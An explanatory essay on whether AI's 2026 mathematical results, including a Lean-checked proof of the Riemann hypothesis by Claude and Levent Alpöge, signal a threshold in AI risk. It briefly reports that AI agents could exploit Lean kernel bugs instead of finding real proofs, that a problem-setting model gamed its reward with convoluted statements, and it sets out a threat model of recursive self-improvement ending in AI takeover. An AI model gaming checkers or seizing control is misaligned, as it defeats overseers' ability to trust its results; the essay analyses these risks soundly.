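# Is AI Mathematics Near a Threshold That Would Rapidly Change the Risk from AI?

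## What is the claim, and what would count as a threshold?

AI mathematics is the use of AI to find, write and check mathematical proofs. In July 2025 its best-known success was still a gold-medal score in a contest for school pupils. During 2026 AI systems began to answer questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked out with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function, which govern how often prime numbers occur. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

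An argument about safety followed almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Williams raises the possibility that the skill behind the proof extends little beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models will keep struggling with tasks such as planning a wedding. The two sides often mean different things by "threshold", and sometimes by "proof".

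### Proofs, contests and open problems

Ideally, a proof is a chain of statements that starts from agreed assumptions, called axioms, and in which every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. In practice, mathematicians write in prose and leave out what they expect colleagues to fill in, so their proofs often contain gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A prose proof is accepted once other mathematicians have read it and judged it correct, but they can be wrong. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal recalls famous papers that failed because of "little linguistic issues".

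Mathematical problems also vary widely in what they require of the solver. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known school contest, allows about an hour and a half per problem. Its setters know that each problem has a solution, usually one that fits on about a page. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, can require far more knowledge, but somebody has to mark the answers. FrontierMath, one of the hardest, therefore requires a number rather than a proof, as a summary on SegmentFault explains. A model can sometimes guess the right number.

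Nobody knows in advance whether a solution to an open problem is within reach, or even whether the statement is true, and the work can take years. Still, not every open problem is harder than every contest problem. Some can be solved by anyone who knows enough earlier results and combines them in a fairly obvious way. "AI has solved an open problem" can therefore mean very little or, if the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a great deal.

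### What Lean checks

A formal proof doesn't need a sympathetic reader, because its author writes it in a language exact enough for a program to check every step. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that Lean translates what the user types down to the axioms and checks that it all holds. A small trusted component, the kernel, does the final check.

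Checking a formal proof is quick, however long it took to find. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker went through the entire proof, 17 million lines of Lean, in three and a quarter minutes on a large machine. This makes formal proof the clearest example of a checkable task, meaning one whose result can be reliably and quickly marked right or wrong, usually by a program. Writing code that has to pass a fixed set of tests is another example. Planning a wedding is not a checkable task, because a plan can't be reliably marked right or wrong.

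Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile the statement, but it will not accept a proof of it. A misstatement is more dangerous when it happens to be true and easy to prove, because there is then a valid proof that does not establish the intended theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* contains the same warning, and puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the category it labels "malicious", for which it recommends the strictest checks.

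In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI mathematics, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the 38 concerns a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its code proves a corollary rather than the main theorem.

The Riemann proof is much easier to trust because the statement it proves is short. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known family of trivial ones, has real part ½. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained it in a definition that experts had vetted. The proof fills 175,187 files. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib,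 and that several independent checkers had accepted it.

Checking a proof with several kernels helps because kernels are software and have bugs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs, including those in Lean's kernel. An agent told to prove something might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), who built one of the newer checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* knowing of no agent that has tried this without being asked to.

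A Lean certificate also doesn't show that anyone has discovered anything. Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, but people had already proved it in the 1990s, and Buzzard says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learned nothing about mathematics from the result. A certificate doesn't guarantee that people can understand the proof, either. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the Riemann argument as 60,000 pages long and nearly unreadable for people. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that such an argument is not a proof, because a proof must give people insight. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but this has little bearing on risk, because a system that can find a correct argument of that length has that ability whether or not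 anyone learns from the argument.

### Four premises

The claim that success in mathematics heralds a rapid change in the risk from AI needs all of the following:

1. AI mathematics is at or near a point of rapid improvement.
2. The ability, or the method that produced it, extends beyond mathematics.
3. What it extends to alters the risk.
4. This will happen soon.

In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the whole argument. Häggström argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, so the best systems may be able to start recursive self-improvement within months. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Häggström sees the process ending with a superintelligent AI that takes control of the world away from people.

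Williams uses the wedding example to deny premise 2. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, objects at a later step. Snider grants that leaps in mathematics will soon lead to leaps in AI research, but does not think catastrophe has become more likely. Snider argues that AI fortunately acquired superhuman research skill before broad autonomy in the real world, so it could work on making AI safe while it is still fairly harmless. Premise 3 therefore concerns whether the risk rises or falls as well as how much it changes, and people who agree that the proof matters can disagree about whether it is bad news.

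Because the claim depends on all four premises, doubts about them compound. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole claim about 41 per cent (0.8⁴), which is still a substantial probability. Showing that one premise is false would not show that AI is safe, since developers also train models directly on software and AI research, and that training could create danger without any progress in mathematics.

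### Ability, speed and danger

An ability threshold is a level of skill above which a system can do a kind of work it could not do before. Work on the Riemann hypothesis gives an example. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a research version of Claude's attempt on the hypothesis. The attempt failed, though it improved a known result about what fraction of the zeros obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. A little over three months later, the hypothesis was proved. The two attempts aren't cleanly comparable because Alpöge steered the later one, so strictly a mathematician and a model crossed the threshold together.

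A speed threshold is a point after which progress speeds up and stays faster. For example, a model might cut the time needed to build its successor from twelve months to six, and that successor might cut the next wait to three. A burst of results, however large, does not count if AI works through the stock of problems that happen to suit it and then returns to its old pace.

A danger threshold is a point after which the likelihood or scale of serious harm rises sharply. One example would be the arrival of a system that could let a small group break the encryption that protects banks and hospitals.

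A system can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the next. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* recounts that when the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, headlines asked whether computers could now outthink people. Deep Blue had crossed an ability threshold, but it could not do anything else and did not help anyone build better computers. Crossing a speed threshold might also be harmless. If pure mathematics permanently became ten times faster, the main harm could be to the journals. A single code-breaking method, however, could do great damage even if AI progress had stalled.

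Yudkowsky says the proof is "like a private company announcing they have produced a million tons" of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, so this uranium is not deadly today, but the worry is that the same production line will carry on enriching it. The comparison has force because an enrichment plant that has reached 15 per cent has already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade. It assumes that an AI that proves great theorems has likewise covered most of the distance to a dangerous one, which is the point in dispute.

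### A sign or a cause

Mathematics could bear on risk in two ways. Success at it may be evidence of wider ability, or the mathematics itself may change the risk by breaking, speeding up or protecting something.

We can tell them apart by imagining that Alpöge had hidden the proof and told only a few colleagues that it existed. The proof would have been just as strong a sign to those colleagues of what Claude can do, but as a cause it would have had no effect. Hiding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make almost no difference, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and anyone who wanted to build on it, including an attacker, could already have done so. Häggström fears such a proof only as a sign.

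Other results can themselves change the risk. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) mentions two results that Anthropic published in July in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. A faster algorithm for training models would speed up AI development. Results can also offer protection, as with con-leche, the checker that took three and a quarter minutes to check the Riemann proof. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and also proved that its checking method cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

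Evidence for one route is not evidence for the other. A model that is useless outside mathematics might still break a cipher. A model's success in mathematics might also be a reliable sign that AI research is about to be automated, even if the model never produces a theorem with any practical use.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning

Yudkowsky's statement includes the historical claim that, over the last three decades, the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign. Naming a problem in advance matters because AI has solved many famous problems, and anyone can pick the most impressive one afterward and call it a warning sign, even though AI may have solved only the problems that were easy for it.

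The older texts do connect the hypothesis with catastrophe, but in a different role, as the goal given to an AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI told to prove it. As Williams retells the scenario, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to get as much calculating power as possible. The story is about a goal pursued without limit, and another very hard problem would have served as well. The AI is already superintelligent, and the disaster comes before any proof. The idea is older than Bostrom's book. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry, tentatively credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and refers readers to a fuller discussion by Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The entry, whose latest version is dated September 2020 in GreaterWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*,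 treats the scenario purely as a failure of goals.

The hypothesis turns up as a warning sign much later. Häggström, who agrees with Yudkowsky that the idea is not new, cites Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet" and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Two years later, Sutherland was running the checks on the proof. Snider links to a December 2024 post in which Yudkowsky named the problem as a dangerous threshold. Häggström had meant to add a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, but found on rereading it that Alexander's example was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Skuse used the hypothesis as a symbol of machine mathematics in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, but the worry there is about what would happen to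 mathematicians.

So the record shows that at least two people, including Yudkowsky, named this sign about two years in advance. It does not show that anyone named it three decades in advance, or that it was the only candidate. Earlier examples may well exist, since much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on mailing lists and in conversation. Two years is still enough to answer the charge that people picked the sign afterwards.

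Miners trusted canaries because they knew carbon monoxide would overcome the birds before it overcame people. Nobody has had the chance to observe a comparable link between the Riemann hypothesis and dangerous AI, and Sutherland's remark offers no argument for one. The closest thing to an argument comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes from March 2026. Tao said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. If that is so, a system that only recombined familiar techniques quickly should have failed, and the value of the warning depends on how the proof was found and who supplied the new ideas.

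## What has AI proved so far, and what part did people play?

For every AI proof, not only the Riemann one, we should ask whether the ideas were new and who supplied them. It also matters who chose the problem, because a company can try a thousand problems and announce only the ten it solved.

### From set questions to an open one

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose within the pupils' time limits. The contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request. Neither company had any say over the problems, and nobody helped the models during the exam. The result could not show much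 originality, though, because contest problems are designed to be solved with techniques that a well-trained pupil has already met.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, set a test closer to real research, called First Proof. They posted ten questions from their own work that they had answered but whose answers they had not published, so no model could have seen the answers in training. AI systems solved more than half. The answers were hard to mark. *Our First Proof submissions* explains that OpenAI at first believed its well-written but incorrect proof for the second question was probably right, and changed its mind after outside experts checked it.

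Somebody already knew the answers to First Proof, but nobody had settled the unit distance conjecture before OpenAI announced on 20 May that its model had disproved it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitable grid give slightly more pairs than there are points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large *n* the number of pairs would stay below *n* to the power 1.01, or any other power above 1. OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit. According to Williams, it was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

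OpenAI chose this problem and did not report in its announcement how many others the model had failed to solve. The decisive idea does seem to have been the model's. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who observed that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Most theorems that people prove also rely on other people's earlier work.

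### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The next big result was on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute set prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. Mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time, which they call blowup. Under the official wording of the problem, a proof of blowup counts as a solution even if a smooth outside force is acting on the fluid.

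On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced such a proof, with a version in Lean. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Each agent is a copy of a model that works through a long series of steps. If every agent ran the whole time, their combined running time was about a century.

The evening before, by American time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released blowup proofs for several related equations, again with a smooth force. The most important case is the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, traces their work to earlier papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

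Tao (2026) also explained the method in a Mastodon post. The method adds a small, fine ripple to one place in a simple flow. The large, slow motion of the flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely disturbs the large motion. Just before blowup, the ripple becomes dominant, and an even finer ripple can then grow on top of it, and so on. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work only with a force that was not fully smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster made it work with a smooth force, with what Tao calls significant AI input. He adds that outside events made them publish far earlier than they had planned.

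Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. The dispute affects how much of the result can be attributed to people, because knowing that a famous problem is within reach, and by which route, is a large part of solving it. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied both. If OpenAI is right, its agents did much more, though people had already published a promising approach in the field. Despite these complaints, Buckmaster called the event "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*).

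Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and found that they do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the argument in the paper, which is the one people will read, is correct. Mathematicians had also begun to use Lean to establish who proved a theorem first. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes the Lean files in the Navier–Stokes affair as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held one result back because its Lean proof wasn't ready.

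On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force, which gives a stronger theorem than OpenAI's. They and Matei Coiculescu did the same for the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes heavy use of AI in both results.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released most of its October papers together on the 6th, in what mathematicians now call "The Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results in 719 files, and Kakaes counts 377, so Williams seems to have counted papers rather than results.

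Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to Kakaes, whose article Torres summarises. For those results, people only chose the problem and posed it. This is good evidence that a model can do research mathematics without guidance, but estimating how often it succeeds would also require knowing how many problems it attempted.

The best-known result of the release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximate answers to hard problems. One such problem is splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. No known efficient method always finds the best split, but one from the 1990s guarantees about 88 per cent of the best. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best split exactly, and that many other problems have similar limits. OpenAI's proof has a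 Lean version. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. This suggests that AI can do more than recombine familiar techniques.

It is difficult to say what is new in most of the other papers. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell a discovery from a competent use of someone else's lemma. According to Huiberts, OpenAI did not bother to attribute ideas properly, and some of the papers contain errors bad enough to warrant retraction.

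The complaint about credit came up again within weeks. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relies on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

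Bylines don't show who did what. OpenAI has named no human author on any mathematical result since May, and a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one such paper was the work of "everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Since June, thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people. David Holmes, who helped write it, points out that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and being embarrassed if it is wrong, and a language model can do only some of these.

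### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these densities gives an estimate, written li(*x*), of how many primes there are up to *x*. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √*x*. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis holds, the error is smaller than √*x* · ln *x* / (8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards.

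For *x* = 1,000,000 the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The error of 130 is well within Schoenfeld's limit of about 550. Anyone can check individual cases like this, but it was hard to prove that there are no exceptions. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mentions hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof removes that condition from all of them.

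### What came from Alpöge and what from Claude

Alpöge describes the work in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Its timeline begins on 6 October with a result that Alpöge calls the Stepanov determinant, which came from the AI of a rival company, OpenAI. It ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about primes in regular sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. OpenAI had also proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through that proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

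Alpöge's proof takes its shape from Stepanov's method. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove an easier version of the hypothesis, which limits how many solutions certain equations have in a number system with only *q* elements. His method uses the fact from school algebra that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting a repeated zero as many times as it repeats. Suppose the equation has *N* solutions, and you can build a polynomial of degree *d* (other than zero itself) that has a zero at each of them, repeated *m* times. Then *N* × *m* is at most *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. For a given degree, more repetition gives a tighter limit, which becomes as tight as the hypothesis requires when *m* is about √*q*.

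This fails for ordinary whole numbers, because a repeated zero is one where the derivative is also zero, and nobody knows what it would mean to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replace the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Each lift in the chain takes the place of one repetition. To handle the primes up to *X*, the chain needs about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million.

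Alpöge reports setting the early direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and steering the work to the real situation that resembled it. By the same account, Claude then took over. It suggested the length √*X*, and "tens" of comparable moments followed. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge writes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, takes Alpöge to be crediting Claude with the whole idea of the chain. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes is vaguer, since Alpöge writes that the simplified setting "led us" to chains of lifts and attributes only the length to Claude. Maier also notes that Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of the argument.

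Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done this on its own, because it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI well. The guidance undoubtedly took place, but that doesn't show the proof was impossible without it. The best evidence for Marcus's view is that Claude failed in August, when Anthropic staff simply asked it to prove the hypothesis. But OpenAI's October result wasn't available then, so Alpöge's guidance was not the only difference between the two attempts. It seems fair to say that Alpöge found the approach and Claude worked out most of the proof. All of this relies on the account of one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude.

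The proof relies mostly on old ideas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and theta lifts and Stepanov's method are older still. By Alpöge's account, the link between separate areas of mathematics seems to be new, and Tao had named such a link as one way the problem might be solved. Experts cannot yet confirm this. One told Kakaes that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

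Anthropic chose the problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already been working on it for over a century, so the company can't have picked it because it looked easy.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no paper. Maier reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than the 60,000 that Landymore gives for the argument. The argument therefore depended entirely on the Lean code, which Williams thinks is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written.

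Volunteers also looked for ways the code could compile without proving the theorem. Lean lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom, or leave a hole in a proof and mark it "sorry". Sutherland had Lean list every axiom that the final theorem relies on, and the list contained only the three standard ones. Lean files can also run commands while they compile, which a malicious author could use to interfere with the checker, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an export of the proof that contains only data. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main tests from scratch, starting with the archive that Alpöge had published. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on.

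When the two communities certified the proof on 21 November, a few of the slowest runs had not finished. Maier notes that they were still going the next morning and that Buzzard was waiting for one. These runs soon mattered less because of a shorter proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein records that a day later it had passed the strictest available test, in which six different kernels all accepted it.

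Hours after Alpöge's proof was announced, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil had not meant to publish it for another year. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to help find problems in it. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo describes the draft as far from ready. Like many earlier attempts, it is incomplete, but if someone can repair it, it will show that a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and the AI proof will look a little less remarkable.

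### VP ≠ VNP and what is still open

On 23 November, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture from the late 1970s called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums with an enormous number of terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it for a table with *n* rows in about *n*³ steps. By the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

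Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Two companies' models proved the same theorem on the same day, so the result is less likely to have depended on one unusually gifted person guiding a model, as the Riemann proof may have. It is harder to judge so soon how much of either argument is new.

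Much remains unproved. The Riemann proof covers the zeta function and the functions used to study primes in regular sequences, but not the wider families of functions that mathematicians would also like it to cover. Alpöge expects one such extension to follow with more time. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to explain why the theory's particles cannot be arbitrarily light, was unsolved in late November.

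The most important open problem is now P versus NP. It resembles VP versus VNP but concerns every possible computer program, not only methods that add and multiply, and a proof that VP ≠ VNP does not prove that P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine still described P versus NP as open on 3 December, in its report on the two VP ≠ VNP proofs. After the results of that November week, Aaronson wrote that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. But Fortnow sees no good approach and does not expect a proof in this lifetime, by people or by machines.

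## Why has AI improved so fast at mathematics?

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof needed two to three days of computing for each of the three Olympiad problems it solved. A little over two years later, models were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Larger models and more computing power explain some of this progress, as they do in other fields. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and a program adjusts the model towards the attempts that a checker accepts.

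Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek have described such training in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about how they trained the models that produced the 2026 proofs, so applying the explanation to those models requires some inference.

### Practice with a checker

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It can then write something that looks like a proof but is often nonsense. Reinforcement learning starts from this model. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and the checker accepts one attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps of that attempt a little more likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model may succeed five times in eight. It also occasionally solves some problems that it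 used to fail every time, and the next round of training can build on those successes.

AlphaProof does this in Lean, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. At every point in a proof, Lean displays the current assumptions and what remains to prove. A network with three billion parameters generates possible next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains. A search program explores the most promising steps, much as a chess program looks ahead. Each step subtracts a point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. Only the steps of successful searches become training data.

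### Where the problems come from

A theorem prover needs many statements to practise on, whereas a chess program can practise forever from one starting position. People had written few such statements in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems from prose, starting with about 2,500 examples that experts had translated by hand. The model turned roughly a million prose problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

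Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, experts judged the translator's attempts at 50 Olympiad problems and found 60 per cent of them correct. The errors matter less for training than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof practised by trying to disprove statements as well as to prove them, so even a false one was useful. Answering the original question does require a correct translation, and for the 2024 contest people translated the problems by hand.

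The translator was weakest in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where it correctly translated a third of the Olympiad problems. AlphaProof was also weak there, solving at best 20 per cent of past Olympiad problems, compared with 76 per cent in number theory. Poor translations may be part of the reason, since they left AlphaProof with fewer realistic problems to practise on.

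Another program selected the statements AlphaProof practised on. It gave priority to new statements and those AlphaProof proved only some of the time, and it allowed a longer search after each failure, up to a limit. When AlphaProof still could not solve a problem, Gemini and some simpler programs generated hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and a copy of AlphaProof trained only on these. All three of AlphaProof's solutions at the 2024 Olympiad came from this extra training.

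Gemini did not get better at writing variants as AlphaProof improved. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) let the problem-setter learn too. One copy of a model set Lean problems and another tried to solve them. The setter was rewarded most for problems that the solver found hard but not impossible. Over a long run this reward failed, because the setter could make a problem hard simply by making it convoluted. Eventually more than 80 per cent of its statements were strings of alternatives joined by "or", and practising on them taught the solver little. Adding a third copy of the model, which marked each problem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved target, prevented this.

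The experiment used 3,323 target problems, from school to undergraduate level. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of them in four million attempts. The version with three roles solved almost a tenth of those, though it had eight million attempts.

### What a checker is worth

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu picked out the steps that worked and fed them back, and after about twelve hours he had proved a simplified version. A person can check a few dozen attempts this way, while Lean can check millions.

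With that much checking, a model that is nearly always wrong can still solve a problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and the attempts are independent. The probability that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, so at least one will almost certainly succeed. A perfect checker can then find a correct attempt without anyone having to read the failures.

A slightly imperfect checker is far less useful. On average, ten of the 10,000 attempts are right and 9,990 are wrong. If the checker passes every right proof but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, it accepts about 100 wrong proofs along with the ten right ones. Only about 9 per cent of the proofs it accepts are right.

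| Share of wrong proofs the checker passes | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

So the rarer correct proofs are, the stricter the checker has to be. A lax checker also harms training, because if nine in ten accepted proofs are wrong, the model mostly learns to write wrong proofs that pass.

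The figure of 0.99995 is too optimistic, because real attempts are not independent, as the calculation assumes. They all come from one model, and if that model lacks a necessary idea, more attempts are unlikely to supply it. For example, a model that averages one success per thousand attempts across ten problems could have a success rate of one in a hundred on one problem and zero on the other nine. Ten thousand attempts at each problem would then solve only that one.

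AlphaProof's results look more like this than like the simple sum. With two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, it solved 33.2 per cent of past Olympiad problems outside geometry. With twelve hours, 360 times as much searching, it solved 43.7 per cent. If every problem had a one-in-three chance of being solved in any two minutes, twelve hours would have been enough to solve practically all of them.

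Training can also make a model's attempts more alike. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a three-dollar experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The fall is weak evidence, because in a set of thirty problems it would be a difference of only one problem.

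### Training a model to grade prose

Lean is close to a perfect checker, but most mathematics is written in prose. The easiest way to train a model to do mathematics in prose is to reward it for getting the right final number. This works well for contests that ask only for an answer. But a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a proof often has no final number to check.

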